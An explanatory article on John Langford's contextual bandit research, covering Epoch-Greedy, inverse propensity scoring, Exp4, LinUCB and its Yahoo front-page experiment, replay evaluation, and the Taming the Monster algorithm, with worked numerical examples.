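# John Langford's contextual bandit research, from Epoch-Greedy to Taming the Monster

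## Learning from one chosen action: the problem and the Epoch-Greedy algorithm

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner, usually a computer program, repeatedly observes a situation, picks one of several actions and finds out how well that action did, but not how well the others would have done. An online news portal faces this problem each time a visitor arrives. It has some information about the visitor, chooses one lead story to show and records whether the visitor clicks on it. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide the pulls between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. The contextual version adds information, called the context, that arrives before each choice and may change which action is best.

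John Langford received his doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 and worked on contextual bandits at Yahoo and then at Microsoft Research. Microsoft's profile of him names him as the principal developer of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine learning program. He left Microsoft in the autumn of 2026, after the company had moved his research group, AI Frontiers, into its Microsoft AI division (Langford, 2026, *The End of AI Frontiers*).

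### The problem, round by round

The general form of the problem dates from 2007, when Langford was at Yahoo and his co-author Tong Zhang was a statistician at Rutgers University. Their paper, *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, assumes a fixed but unknown probability distribution over contexts and rewards. Each of T rounds begins with an independent draw of a context x and K rewards from that distribution, with one reward between 0 and 1 for each of K actions. The learner observes x, picks an action a, and receives the reward r(a). The other K−1 rewards stay hidden, which is why the feedback is called "partial". The motivating example was online advertising, where the context is the web page, the action is the choice of one advertisement, and the reward is the revenue from a click.

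A learner needs something to be judged against, and here that is a policy class. A policy is a rule that maps every context to an action, and the class is a set of N such rules that the designer fixes in advance, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of the best of them:

regret = (total reward of the best policy in the class over T rounds) − (total reward the learner collected)

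Langford and Zhang take expected values of both terms. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A learner can have low regret and still perform poorly if even the best rule in its class is poor.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, so a program can score any action and any policy after the fact. Nobody can supply such answers for a news portal. In a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *SDS 275* (2019), Langford said that an editor could not have learned from his reading history that he wanted stories about Ukraine, where his wife comes from. Full reinforcement learning is harder than the contextual bandit because an action also changes the situations that come later, as a move in chess does. A contextual bandit learner optimises only the immediate reward, and the next context comes from the same distribution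 whatever the learner has just done. Langford said in the interview that he would expect managing the flow of work through a factory to need more than this, because a factory carries so much state from one moment to the next.

Researchers had studied versions of the problem under several names before 2007. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2011) lists the partial-label problem, the associative bandit problem, associative reinforcement learning and bandits with expert advice. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Balashov and colleagues, 2019) credits Langford and Zhang with coining the present name, although their paper's title in the conference proceedings uses an older one, *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information*. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and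 Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a closely related model from 2005 that tied rewards to contexts through a known family of formulas, and attributes to Langford and Zhang the general model for finitely many actions, which needs no such formula.

### Why logs of past choices mislead

Even a portal with millions of logged clicks can go wrong if it simply trains a model on the log, shows each visitor the story with the highest predicted click rate, and retrains as new data arrives. Suppose that visitors come from New York or Seattle and that stories are about finance or technology. The portal starts with a rule of thumb, showing technology stories to visitors from New York and finance stories to visitors from Seattle.

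| Visitor and story | True click rate | Estimate after first log | Estimate after second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, finance | 1 | 0.5 (guess) | 0.597 (guess) |
| New York, technology | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seattle, finance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Seattle, technology | 0.79 | 0.5 (guess) | 0.79 |

The first log covers two of the four combinations, and with enough visits the estimates for those two are exact. The model has no data on the other two, and a typical model will predict something like the average of what it has observed, 0.5. By these estimates, the portal should switch Seattle to technology, since 0.5 beats 0.4, and keep showing technology to New York, since 0.6 beats 0.5. After the portal makes the change, the second log corrects the estimate for technology in Seattle to 0.79 but still contains no data on finance in New York. The prediction for that combination rises to 0.597,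 the average of the three known rates. This is still below 0.6, so the portal keeps showing technology to New York and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

More data cannot help, because every estimate based on data is already correct. A better learning algorithm cannot help either. If the two cities send equal numbers of visitors, the portal gets 0.695 clicks per visit, while showing finance to New York and technology to Seattle would get 0.895. Even showing everyone finance would get 0.70, slightly more than the portal gets now.

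Filling the empty cell by a fixed schedule can bias the results. Suppose the portal shows technology by day and finance by night in both cities. If people read more about finance while the markets are open, the night-time figures understate its appeal. Time of day is then a confounder, a hidden influence on both the choice and the outcome. Choosing at random removes all confounders, including those nobody has thought of. The actions don't need equal probabilities, as long as each has some chance of being chosen and the portal records that chance.

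### Inverse propensity scoring

That recorded chance, the propensity p(a), turns a partly observed round into a usable substitute for a fully observed one. For the chosen action, divide the reward by its propensity; for every other action, write down zero. The estimate for any action b is then correct on average, because the learner picks b with probability p(b) and the two factors cancel:

E[estimate for b] = p(b) · r(b)/p(b) + (1 − p(b)) · 0 = r(b)

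An estimator with this property is unbiased. Langford and Zhang prove the property for uniform choice, where p(a) = 1/K and dividing by p(a) means multiplying by K. They note that the result extends to other probabilities, and they trace the idea to James Heckman's 1979 work on sample selection.

Suppose the portal shows finance to one New York visitor in ten and technology to the rest. In 1,000 visits, it gets about 100 clicks on 100 finance stories and 540 clicks on 900 technology stories. Counting each finance click as 1/0.1 = 10 gives a total of 1,000, or 1 per visit. Counting each technology click as 1/0.9 gives 600, or 0.6 per visit. These estimates match the true click rates, even though the portal rarely showed finance.

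The same calculation can estimate the average reward a policy would have earned. It adds up reward divided by propensity over the rounds where the policy's action matches the logged one, then divides by the total number of rounds. One log can therefore be used to evaluate all N policies. Langford and Zhang contrast this with running an ordinary bandit algorithm that treats each policy as a separate slot machine, for which the regret bound grows in proportion to N. That approach ignores that many policies choose the same action in a given context, so a single reward is informative about all of them. Sharing the data reduces the dependence on N to a logarithm.

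The drawback of this method is high variance. Dividing a reward by a small propensity gives a large number that occurs rarely, so the estimates vary widely. When actions are chosen uniformly, a single estimate can be as large as K, and the method needs roughly K times as many rounds to be as accurate as it would be with fully labelled data.

### Exp4: good regret at a high price per round

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had already published an algorithm with a strong guarantee, Exp4, in 1995. It was designed for a setting in which an adversary may choose the rewards and nothing has to come from a fixed distribution. Exp4 starts by giving every policy equal weight. In each round, every policy recommends an action for the current context, and the algorithm picks an action at random. Each action's probability is close to the share of total weight held by the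 policies that recommended it, with a small minimum to keep propensities from getting too near zero. Exp4 then estimates each policy's reward by inverse propensity scoring and multiplies the policy's weight by an exponential function of that estimate. Policies that recommended a rewarded action gain weight relative to the others, so over time the algorithm increasingly follows the policies that do well.

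The expected regret of Exp4 is of order √(KT ln N). Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the standard rate is √(T ln N) when all K rewards are visible in every round, so partial feedback increases the experience needed by only a factor of K. They also found that Exp4's regret in a single run can be much higher than expected because of the variance of its estimates. Their modified version, Exp4.P, achieves the same rate with high probability.

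In each round, both versions need a recommendation from all N policies and an update to all N weights, so running time grows linearly with N. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015) note this drawback in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*. Useful policy classes are enormous. If visitors are sorted into 20 segments and each segment can be shown any of 10 stories, there are 10^20 policies. This hardly affects the regret bound, which depends on ln N, only about 46 here, but no computer can update 10^20 weights for each page view. Some classes have enough structure for a shortcut, such as the prunings of a decision tree, which Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, but in general there is none.

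### How Epoch-Greedy works

Supervised learning has the same difficulty with large classes and deals with it routinely. Nobody finds a good decision tree by scoring every possible tree; a training routine searches the class and returns a good one. Langford and Zhang built Epoch-Greedy around such a routine. The algorithm runs in epochs, and each epoch has three steps:

1. Observe the context, pick one action uniformly at random, and store the context, the action and its reward.
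2. Refit: find the policy in the class with the highest total reward on the stored random rounds, counting only rounds where the policy's action matches the stored one. (The factor K is the same for every policy and drops out.)
3. Follow that policy for a computed number of rounds, storing nothing, and then start the next epoch.

The first step is pure exploration, acting to gain information, and the third is pure exploitation, acting on the best current estimate. Any standard learning method can do the refitting. If it finds only an approximately best policy, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error. On his page *Interactive Machine Learning*, Langford describes Epoch-Greedy as the first practical algorithm for the setting.

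How long should each run of exploitation last? It is easiest to start with a learner that has been told T. Such a learner should do all its exploring first, because moving an exploration round ahead of an exploitation round can only improve the policy in use during the latter. Suppose it explores for n rounds. Each of these costs at most 1 in regret, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_n be the average regret per round of the policy that looks best after n random rounds. The total is then at most

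n + (T − n) ε_n

A longer exploration phase raises the first term and lowers the second. For a finite class of N policies, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, gives ε_n of order √(K ln N / n) when applied to all the policies at once. The K reflects the variance of inverse propensity scoring, and the ln N accounts for the chance that some of the N policies look good by luck.

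Drop the small −n inside the bracket, set constants to 1, and the quantity to minimise is n + T√(K ln N / n). Its derivative is zero at

n = (T/2)^(2/3) (K ln N)^(1/3)

At this point the second term equals exactly 2n, so the total is 3n, and the regret is of order T^(2/3)(K ln N)^(1/3).

With K = 10 actions, N = 1,000,000 policies, T = 1,000,000 rounds and all constants still at 1, K ln N is about 138, and the formula gives about 32,600 exploration rounds. After those, ε_n is about 0.065, and the remaining 967,400 rounds add about 63,000 to the regret, bringing the total to about 95,600. The √(KT ln N) rate of Exp4 gives about 11,750, an eighth as much, and with every reward visible the figure would be about 3,700. If a reward is a click, Epoch-Greedy's bound corresponds to about 95,600 lost clicks in a million visits. These figures are guarantees computed with convenient constants, so their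 ratios are more meaningful than their absolute values. The ratio of Epoch-Greedy's bound to Exp4's grows as the sixth root of T, so it doubles when the number of rounds rises 64-fold.

A portal's operator does not know in advance how many visitors it will have, so Epoch-Greedy divides the rounds into epochs. In epoch ℓ the learner has data from ℓ random rounds, and the policy it learns from them loses about ε_ℓ per round. Langford and Zhang let it exploit that policy for 1/ε_ℓ rounds, rounded up. The total loss from exploitation in an epoch is then about the same as the loss from the single exploration round, and no epoch loses more than 3 in total. As the policy improves, each epoch has more exploitation rounds. In the worked example, the first hundred or so epochs alternate one random round with one greedy round, and by epoch 13,800 each random round is followed by ten greedy ones.

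The last step is to count the epochs. Let n be the ideal exploration length when T is known. Every epoch after the n-th includes at least 1/ε_n exploitation rounds, because ε never increases, so at most about (T − n)ε_n more epochs fit into the remaining time. The total number of epochs is therefore at most n + (T − n)ε_n, the same expression as before, and the regret is at most three times the best bound available when T is known. In the worked example, the epoch schedule makes roughly 65,000 random choices, twice the ideal number, and its regret bound is about 130,000.

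### Easier cases, and what the algorithm wastes

The T^(2/3) rate is a worst case. If the best policy beats the second best by a fixed gap Δ in expected reward, the learner can soon identify it with high confidence from random rounds and then exploit for much longer stretches. Langford and Zhang estimate the gap from the stored data, so the learner does not have to know Δ beforehand. They let the length of exploitation grow exponentially with the number of random rounds times the squared gap. Regret is then of order K(ln N + ln T)/Δ², which is logarithmic in T. They state that neither Exp4 nor any simple modification of it can achieve this.

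How much this helps depends on the gap Δ. In the worked case, with constants again set to 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a regret bound of about 27,600, and a gap of 0.01 gives 2.8 million, which is more than the total reward available. Large policy classes tend to contain near-copies of their best member, so small gaps are probably the norm. For example, two decision trees may differ only in one rare branch. Langford and Zhang suggest falling back on the worst-case schedule when the estimated gap is small.

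Epoch-Greedy has another advantage over Exp4 that does not require a gap. Its analysis works with any supervised learning error bound in place of √(K ln N / n), including bounds for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, a technical limit on their flexibility. For these classes ln N is infinite, so Exp4's guarantee gives no finite bound.

The main waste is in the third step, where Epoch-Greedy throws away everything it observes while exploiting, which in the worked case with known T is 97 per cent of all rounds. It does this because of inverse propensity scoring. During exploitation the current policy's action has propensity 1 and every other action has propensity 0, so the rewards carry no information about policies that would have acted differently, and adding them to the store would bias the next fit towards the policy already in use. The random rounds are also wasteful, because they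 keep trying all K actions equally often, including those that thousands of earlier rounds have shown to be bad in that context.

Exp4 has neither fault, since it learns from every round and shifts its probabilities as evidence comes in, but it has to maintain all N weights. At the end of their paper, Langford and Zhang left open whether a better designed algorithm could have both Exp4's dependence on T and Epoch-Greedy's ability to handle very large classes. The algorithm in *Taming the Monster* achieved this in 2014.

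## Exploring where estimates are uncertain: LinUCB and the Yahoo front page

For the plain multi-armed bandit, statisticians already had a more efficient way to explore than Epoch-Greedy's uniform random rounds. Their rule computes an upper confidence bound for each machine, which is an optimistic but still plausible value for its average payout, and plays the machine with the highest bound. A machine can have a high bound because it has paid well or because the gambler has hardly tried it. If the optimism was justified, the gambler earns a good reward; otherwise, the new data lower the bound and the gambler moves on.

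*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) extended this rule to problems with contexts. Langford wrote the paper with Lihong Li and Wei Chu at Yahoo and Robert Schapire of Princeton, one of the inventors of Exp4. Unlike Exp4 and Epoch-Greedy, their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that the expected reward of an action is a weighted sum of the context's features. If d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) describe the visitor, action a has an expected reward of θ_a·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, for some unknown weights θ_a. This is a form of realizability, the assumption that some function in the model class gives the true expected reward exactly. The learner estimates d weights per action and no longer needs a list of N policies. Its regret is measured against the action with the highest expected reward in each round.

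### Estimate plus uncertainty

For each action, LinUCB keeps two running summaries of the rounds in which it chose that action. One is a d-by-d matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and the other is a vector b, which starts at zero. Each round then has three steps:

1. For every action, compute the estimated weights θ = A⁻¹b.
2. Give every action the score θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x) and choose the action with the highest score.
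3. Observe the reward r, then add xxᵀ to the chosen action's A and r·x to its b.

The estimate in the first step comes from ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero while data are scarce. The square root in the second step measures uncertainty, which shrinks as the portal shows the article to more visitors like this one. The designer sets α, which controls how much the uncertainty counts.

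In the simplest case, every visitor has the same single feature, equal to 1. Then A is one more than the number of displays, and b is the number of clicks. Suppose an older article has 10 clicks in 99 displays. Its estimate is 10/100 = 0.10 and its uncertainty is √(1/100) = 0.1. A new article with no clicks in 3 displays has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5. At α = 1 the scores are 0.20 and 0.50, so LinUCB shows the new article. After 21 more displays without a click, the new article's score falls to 0.20, and LinUCB switches to the older one. At α = 0.2 the scores are 0.12 and 0.10, so LinUCB shows the older article. The new one may then never get a fourth display, even if its true click rate is 0.3, because LinUCB updates an article's score only after showing it.

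The same arithmetic applies to the portal that never showed finance stories in New York. With one feature per city, an untried combination has a score of α, while the score of technology in New York settles near 0.6. If α is above 0.6, LinUCB tries finance there and finds the story that everyone clicks. At α = 0.5, it never shows finance in New York, just like the greedy portal.

Li and colleagues give a formula, α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), meant to keep the true expected reward within the uncertainty band with probability 1 − δ. For 95 per cent confidence, α is about 2.36, which would give the new article a score of 1.18, above the maximum possible click rate of 1. They note that the formula may be too cautious in practice, and they chose α by testing values on data.

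This version of LinUCB uses a "disjoint" model, in which every article has its own weights, so a click on one article doesn't affect the estimates for any other. The "hybrid" model adds a second weighted sum, β·z, where z describes the visitor and article together and all articles share the weights β. If a group of visitors has liked earlier articles about politics, a new politics article starts with a favourable estimate for that group. Both versions require little computation. The disjoint version's computation per round grows linearly with the number of articles and at most cubically with the number of features. Editors can add or remove articles at any time.

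### Testing a learner on a log

Testing LinUCB on Yahoo's live visitors would have been expensive, and a poor algorithm drives visitors away. Inverse propensity scoring can evaluate a fixed policy from a log, but a learning algorithm is harder to evaluate because its choices depend on the rewards of its earlier choices. Li and colleagues used a method now known as replay, which needs a log of articles picked uniformly at random. The evaluator goes through the log in order and presents each context to the algorithm. If the algorithm picks the article that the portal showed, the evaluator reveals whether the visitor clicked, counts the result and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the event and leaves the algorithm unchanged.

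The replay method is unbiased because the logged article was drawn uniformly at random, independently of the visitor and of everything before. With K articles in the pool, the algorithm's choice matches the logged article with probability 1/K, whichever article it picks. Discarding the mismatches therefore doesn't skew the mix of visitors or outcomes, and the remaining events are distributed like live traffic. The proof shows, round by round, that every possible history of T rounds has the same probability in replay as it would have live. Since one event in K survives on average, testing T rounds takes about KT logged events. With a pool of about 20 articles, 36 million events yield about 1.8 million usable rounds.

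### The experiment on Yahoo's Today Module

The Today Module was the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. It highlighted one article from a pool that human editors refreshed hourly. In May 2009 Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles in a random sample of visits. Li and colleagues used about 4.7 million events from 1 May to tune each algorithm's parameter, and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May to compare the algorithms (the paper's abstract says "over 33 million").

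Yahoo knew over a thousand things about each visitor, including age group, gender, location and past reading. The researchers compressed these into six features. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant. To keep business figures secret, they reported every click-through rate as a multiple of the rate from choosing articles at random.

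They also imagined splitting the traffic into a small "learning bucket", where an algorithm explores, and a larger "deployment bucket", where the portal shows each visitor the article with the highest current estimate. The table gives the deployment results, first with all the data available for learning and then with a random 1 per cent of it. The baseline, ε-greedy, shows a random article with a fixed probability ε and otherwise the one with the best record. With features added, it is closely related to Epoch-Greedy.

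| Algorithm | All data | Gain over baseline | 1% of data | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features (baseline) | 1.596 | – | 1.234 | – |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 0% | 1.354 | 9.7% |
| UCB, separate copy per visitor group | 1.781 | 11.6% | 1.398 | 13.3% |
| ε-greedy, disjoint model | 1.769 | 10.8% | 1.262 | 2.3% |
| LinUCB, disjoint model | 1.795 | 12.5% | 1.382 | 12.0% |
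| ε-greedy, hybrid model | 1.739 | 9.0% | 1.342 | 8.8% |
| LinUCB, hybrid model | 1.730 | 8.4% | 1.482 | 20.1% |

Most of disjoint LinUCB's 12.5 per cent gain, the paper's headline figure, comes from personalization. Giving ε-greedy the same six features raises its rate by 10.8 per cent, and replacing its random exploration with LinUCB's adds only 1.5 per cent more. Better exploration could add little, at least for algorithms without features. The best policy that ignores the visitor, chosen with hindsight, scored 1.615, and plain ε-greedy was already within about 1 per cent of that.

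With 1 per cent of the data, UCB without any features gains 9.7 per cent, purely from exploring better. ε-greedy gains 8.8 per cent from hybrid features alone, and hybrid LinUCB does 10.4 per cent better than that. Exploration and personalization now contribute about equally. Sharing weights across articles also helps here, whereas with plentiful data the hybrid model did slightly worse than the disjoint one. Li and colleagues meant the small samples to imitate a site with far more articles than editors could pick by hand, where LinUCB's advantage would matter most.

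Each number in the table comes from a single run. The researchers considered the results reliable because the dataset was large and replay is unbiased, but a single run of an unbiased method can still be misleading. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) give an extreme example in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, a follow-up presented in February 2011. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an algorithm uses the first context like a coin toss to choose one permanently. Its expected reward is 0.5 per round, but every run produces an average reward of either 0 or 1, however long the log is.

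Real algorithms were much steadier. The follow-up reports 100 runs of each of three algorithms on random halves of a log of 4 million visits. LinUCB averaged 1.387 with a standard deviation of 0.016, UCB 1.328 with 0.019, and ε-greedy 1.266 with 0.031. These standard deviations are 1 to 2.5 per cent of the averages. On a log 18 times as large, they should be roughly a quarter of that, if they shrink with the square root of the log's size as usual. By that estimate, the 10 per cent gains from personalization are well beyond chance, but disjoint LinUCB's 0.8 per cent lead over UCB run separately for each visitor group is not. The two methods should behave alike on these features anyway, since about 85 per cent of visitors belonged mainly to one of the five groups.

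### Replay against live traffic

The follow-up also compared click rates from replay with those on the live site. For a fixed policy in November 2009, the daily rates were very close. Three learning algorithms were harder to check, because editors could force an article onto the page and the logs did not record when they did. The researchers therefore computed the ratio of replayed to live click rate for each algorithm on each day, and found that the ratios moved together across algorithms. A line relating the ratios for a most-popular-article rule and a version of it split by age and gender had a slope of 1.019, and the slope for the same rule and a fully personalized one was 1.113.

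All three live algorithms were ε-greedy variants, and neither paper reports a live test of LinUCB. The slope of 1.113 also differs from 1 by about as much as the whole gain from personalization in the first experiment. The comparison is good evidence that replay can identify a clearly better algorithm, but weaker evidence about gaps of a few per cent.

Replay is also less reliable for news, because articles go stale. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that an algorithm in replay sees only one visitor in K during an article's short life, which favours simple algorithms that learn quickly. They think this is probably why an algorithm much like UCB, which ignored context, won a public contest on Yahoo's data. The bias probably worked against LinUCB in the 2010 experiment, since LinUCB has more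 to learn about each article than plain UCB.

The International World Wide Web Conference Committee (2023) gave its Seoul Test of Time Award to the LinUCB paper, which was then thirteen years old and had more than 2,730 citations. The award committee's chair praised both the algorithm and the offline evaluation method.

### Where the assumptions fail

LinUCB's formula for α treats past rewards as independent given the features, but early rewards affect which articles are shown later. An article with an unlucky start is shown less often, so its low estimate stays uncorrected, while a lucky one soon collects enough data to correct its estimate. A year later, Wei Chu, Lihong Li and Robert Schapire, who had developed LinUCB with Langford, repaired the theory with Lev Reyzin in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (2011). Their algorithm divides past rounds among about ln T sets,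 each with its own target for precision, and starts with the coarsest. If an action's uncertainty exceeds the target, the algorithm picks that action and adds the round to that set. Otherwise, it drops the actions that look clearly worse and moves on to the next set. Whether a round enters a set therefore depends on uncertainty, which is calculated from features and not from that set's rewards, so the rewards within each set remain independent.

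When all actions share one set of weights, this modified algorithm has regret of order √(Td), up to logarithmic factors. Chu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than √(Td) in general. They add that plain LinUCB is probably good enough in practice.

Another fix keeps the algorithm intact and widens the uncertainty band. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, also from 2011, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, lists the LinUCB paper among several that made the independence mistake. It derives a band that stays valid when past rewards influence later choices. For six features, a million rounds and 95 per cent confidence, this band corresponds to an α of about 5.4 instead of 2.36, assuming the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1.

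Tuning α by trial usually produces a confidence band with no guarantee. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be harmless. If the available actions form a smoothly curved set, such as a ball, regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed α above zero. If they form a polygon, a small enough α leads with constant probability to regret proportional to T, as happened to the portal with α at 0.5. A short list of articles is more like the polygon because it has corners, although variety among visitors may supply some of the missing exploration.

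More data does not fix a wrong linear model. Suppose an article appeals to the young and the old but not to the middle-aged, and age enters the model as a single number. No straight line fits this pattern. The uncertainty term measures only a lack of data, so it shrinks as displays accumulate, even though the estimate is still wrong. The Yahoo experiment hardly tested this problem because its features were close to group labels, and with pure group labels a linear model is one average per group. Chu and colleagues left open how to compete with the best linear predictor when no linear predictor is exactly right. On *Interactive Machine Learning*, Langford summarizes a later paper of his as showing that assuming realizability is useless in the worst case but "extremely powerful" in special cases.

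LinUCB also works less well when feedback arrives late, because it picks the same article for every visitor with the same features until A and b change. If the portal in the one-feature example updates its records every 1,000 visits, all 1,000 visitors see the untested article. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by drawing a set of weights at random, in proportion to their probability given the data, and picking the best action for those weights. It still shows uncertain articles, but different visitors see different ones.

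Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delayed feedback in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). In a simulation with 10 articles and a million rounds, plain UCB's regret rose from 24,145 with immediate feedback to 226,220 when feedback came every 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling's regret rose from 9,105 to 59,256. On real advertisements with simulated clicks and hourly updates, the best setting of Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.72 per cent, compared with 4.14 for LinUCB and 5.00 for a rule that never deliberately explored. In a replay of 34 million Yahoo news events, the UCB method did well with a 10-minute delay but fell clearly behind the randomized methods with an hour's delay.

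Because LinUCB chooses deterministically, its logs, like those from Epoch-Greedy's exploitation rounds, can't support inverse propensity scoring for a policy that would have chosen differently. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, show that the method then counts the reward of every unshown option as zero and underestimates the new policy. They report that large commercial systems still often log this way. For ranked lists, where a visitor may click on any of several items, they replace the propensities with estimated click probabilities. This doesn't work for a portal that shows one story at a time, and Yahoo could evaluate LinUCB offline only because it had chosen stories at random for some visits.

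## Optimal exploration with few calls to a supervised learner: Taming the Monster

Langford and Zhang had asked whether an algorithm could match Exp4's regret, of order √(KT ln N), without keeping a weight for each of N policies. To search the policy class without these weights, later papers assume an optimization oracle, a supervised learning routine that takes a list of contexts with a reward for every action and returns the policy with the highest total reward on the list. Epoch-Greedy's refitting step already uses such a routine. The rewards don't have to be real, so an algorithm can also use the oracle to answer other questions about the policy class by choosing suitable made-up rewards.

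### The monster paper

*Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Dudik, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) was the first paper to show that this is possible. Langford and Zhang were among its seven authors. The argument starts from the fact that, under inverse propensity scoring, each round's estimate of a policy's reward has a variance of at most 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner picks the action the policy recommends. Choosing actions uniformly makes 1/p equal to K for every policy, but it spends most rounds on actions that no good policy recommends.

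Suppose there are ten actions and the data have already ruled out all but a few policies. In contexts where the remaining policies agree, the learner can pick their common action almost every time, so 1/p is close to 1. Where they split between two actions, it can pick each about half the time, so 1/p is about 2. In both cases the learner rarely tries the other actions, and 1/p is well below the 10 that uniform choice would give.

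Dudik and colleagues prove that even with thousands of surviving policies, a single set of probabilities can keep the variance near K for every policy at once. Suppose an opponent picks the policy to be evaluated at random, in proportions the learner knows. If the learner mixes policies in the same proportions, the average of 1/p is the sum of p × 1/p over the actions, which is at most K. Because the learner can do this for any proportions, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some single mixture works against every opponent, and therefore for every policy. An algorithm that finds this mixture in each round and drops policies that fall clearly behind has regret of at most 16√(2KT ln(4T²N/δ)) with probability 1 − δ.

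This algorithm, Policy Elimination, is impractical because it needs an explicit list of surviving policies and exact knowledge of how contexts are distributed. The paper's second algorithm, Randomized UCB, uses the contexts seen so far and accesses the policy class only through the oracle. It has the same regret rate up to logarithmic factors, and its running time depends on ln N instead of N. But it relies on the ellipsoid method, a slow general technique for convex optimization, which takes about t⁵K⁴ oracle calls in round t. Even with infrequent updates, the total is on the order of T⁵, or 10³⁰ calls for a million rounds. On *Interactive Machine Learning*, Langford writes that he and his co-authors call this work the "monster paper".

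The paper also shows that if rewards arrive τ rounds late, a modified Policy Elimination has a regret bound with τ + √T in place of √T. Over a million rounds, a delay of 1,000 rounds doubles the bound. When an adversary chooses the rewards, the same delay multiplies regret by √τ, or about 32.

### The 2014 algorithm

Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, kept the low-variance mixture and found a much faster way to compute it. Langford was again an author, as were Lihong Li and Robert Schapire from the LinUCB paper. Their algorithm, which they named ILOVETOCONBANDITS, gives a positive weight to only a small number of policies. Each round has three steps:

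1. Observe the context. With probability Kμ, pick an action uniformly at random; otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights and follow it.
2. Store the context, the action, its reward and its propensity.
3. If the round ends an epoch, compute new weights from everything stored so far.

If the weights add up to less than 1, the remainder goes to the policy with the best estimated reward. The first step gives every action a probability of at least μ, which shrinks over time roughly as √(ln N/(Kt)). With K = 10 and N = T = 1,000,000, μ falls to about 0.0012 by the last round, when the probability of exploring uniformly is Kμ, or about 1.2 per cent.

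The new weights have to satisfy two constraints. Let Q(π) be the weight of policy π, and let R(π) be its estimated regret per round, meaning how far its estimated reward falls short of the best estimate. With c a constant, the constraints are:

- Exploitation: the sum of Q(π)·R(π) over all policies is at most 2Kcμ.
- Exploration: for every policy π, the average of 1/p over past contexts is at most 2K + R(π)/(cμ), where p is the probability of the action that π recommends.

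The proof uses c = 100, but the example is easier to follow with c = 1. The exploitation constraint then limits average estimated regret to 2Kμ, or about 0.024 per round. Over T rounds this totals 2√(KT ln N), which matches Exp4's rate. The exploration constraint limits variance to 20 for the policy that looks best and to about 105 for a policy that seems to lose 0.1 per round. Roughly speaking, the learner has to pick the first policy's actions at least one time in 20, but the second policy's only one time in 105.

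The estimate of a bad policy's regret only has to be accurate enough to show that the policy is bad. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy's true regret is at most twice its estimated regret plus a term of order Kμ. Keeping estimated regret low therefore keeps true regret low.

This explains the advantage over uniform exploration. In the worked example, Epoch-Greedy chose its policy using only the data from its 32,600 random rounds, with an error of about 0.065. The 2014 algorithm learns from every round, and the variance of its reward estimates is at most about 2K for the policies that matter most. After a million rounds, its error is √(2K ln N/T), or about 0.017.

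These figures again omit constants. With c = 100 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the explicit bound in the paper's appendix exceeds 20 million for this example, although the learner cannot lose more than a million.

### Finding the weights

There are N exploration constraints, one for each policy, so checking them one by one would be as slow as Exp4. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats two steps. It first scales all the weights down if they break a slightly stricter version of the exploitation constraint. It then looks for a policy whose variance is above its limit and raises that policy's weight. It stops when there is no such policy.

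The search takes one oracle call. A policy's variance and its estimated regret are both averages over past rounds, and in each round they depend only on which action the policy recommends. The algorithm can therefore build an artificial dataset in which each action's reward is its inverse propensity estimate plus a bonus of cμ/p. The policy with the highest total on this dataset is the one that exceeds its limit by the most, so if it is within its limit, all N policies are. With c = 1, an action that the current weights choose half the time gets a bonus of 0.0024, while an action at the minimum probability gets a bonus of 1. Like LinUCB's uncertainty term, the bonus favours actions about which the data contain little information.

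To show that the loop ends, Agarwal and colleagues define a potential function, a single number that measures progress. It adds a measure of how far the action probabilities are from uniform to a measure of estimated regret. When a policy violates its variance limit, raising its weight reduces the potential. After t rounds, the argument has three parts:

- The potential starts at no more than tμ ln(1/(Kμ))/(1 − Kμ) and is never negative.
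- Scaling the weights down never increases it.
- Each weight increase lowers it by at least tμ²/(4(1 − Kμ)).

Dividing the first quantity by the last gives at most 4 ln(1/(Kμ))/μ increases. Improving one weight at a time in this way is called coordinate descent.

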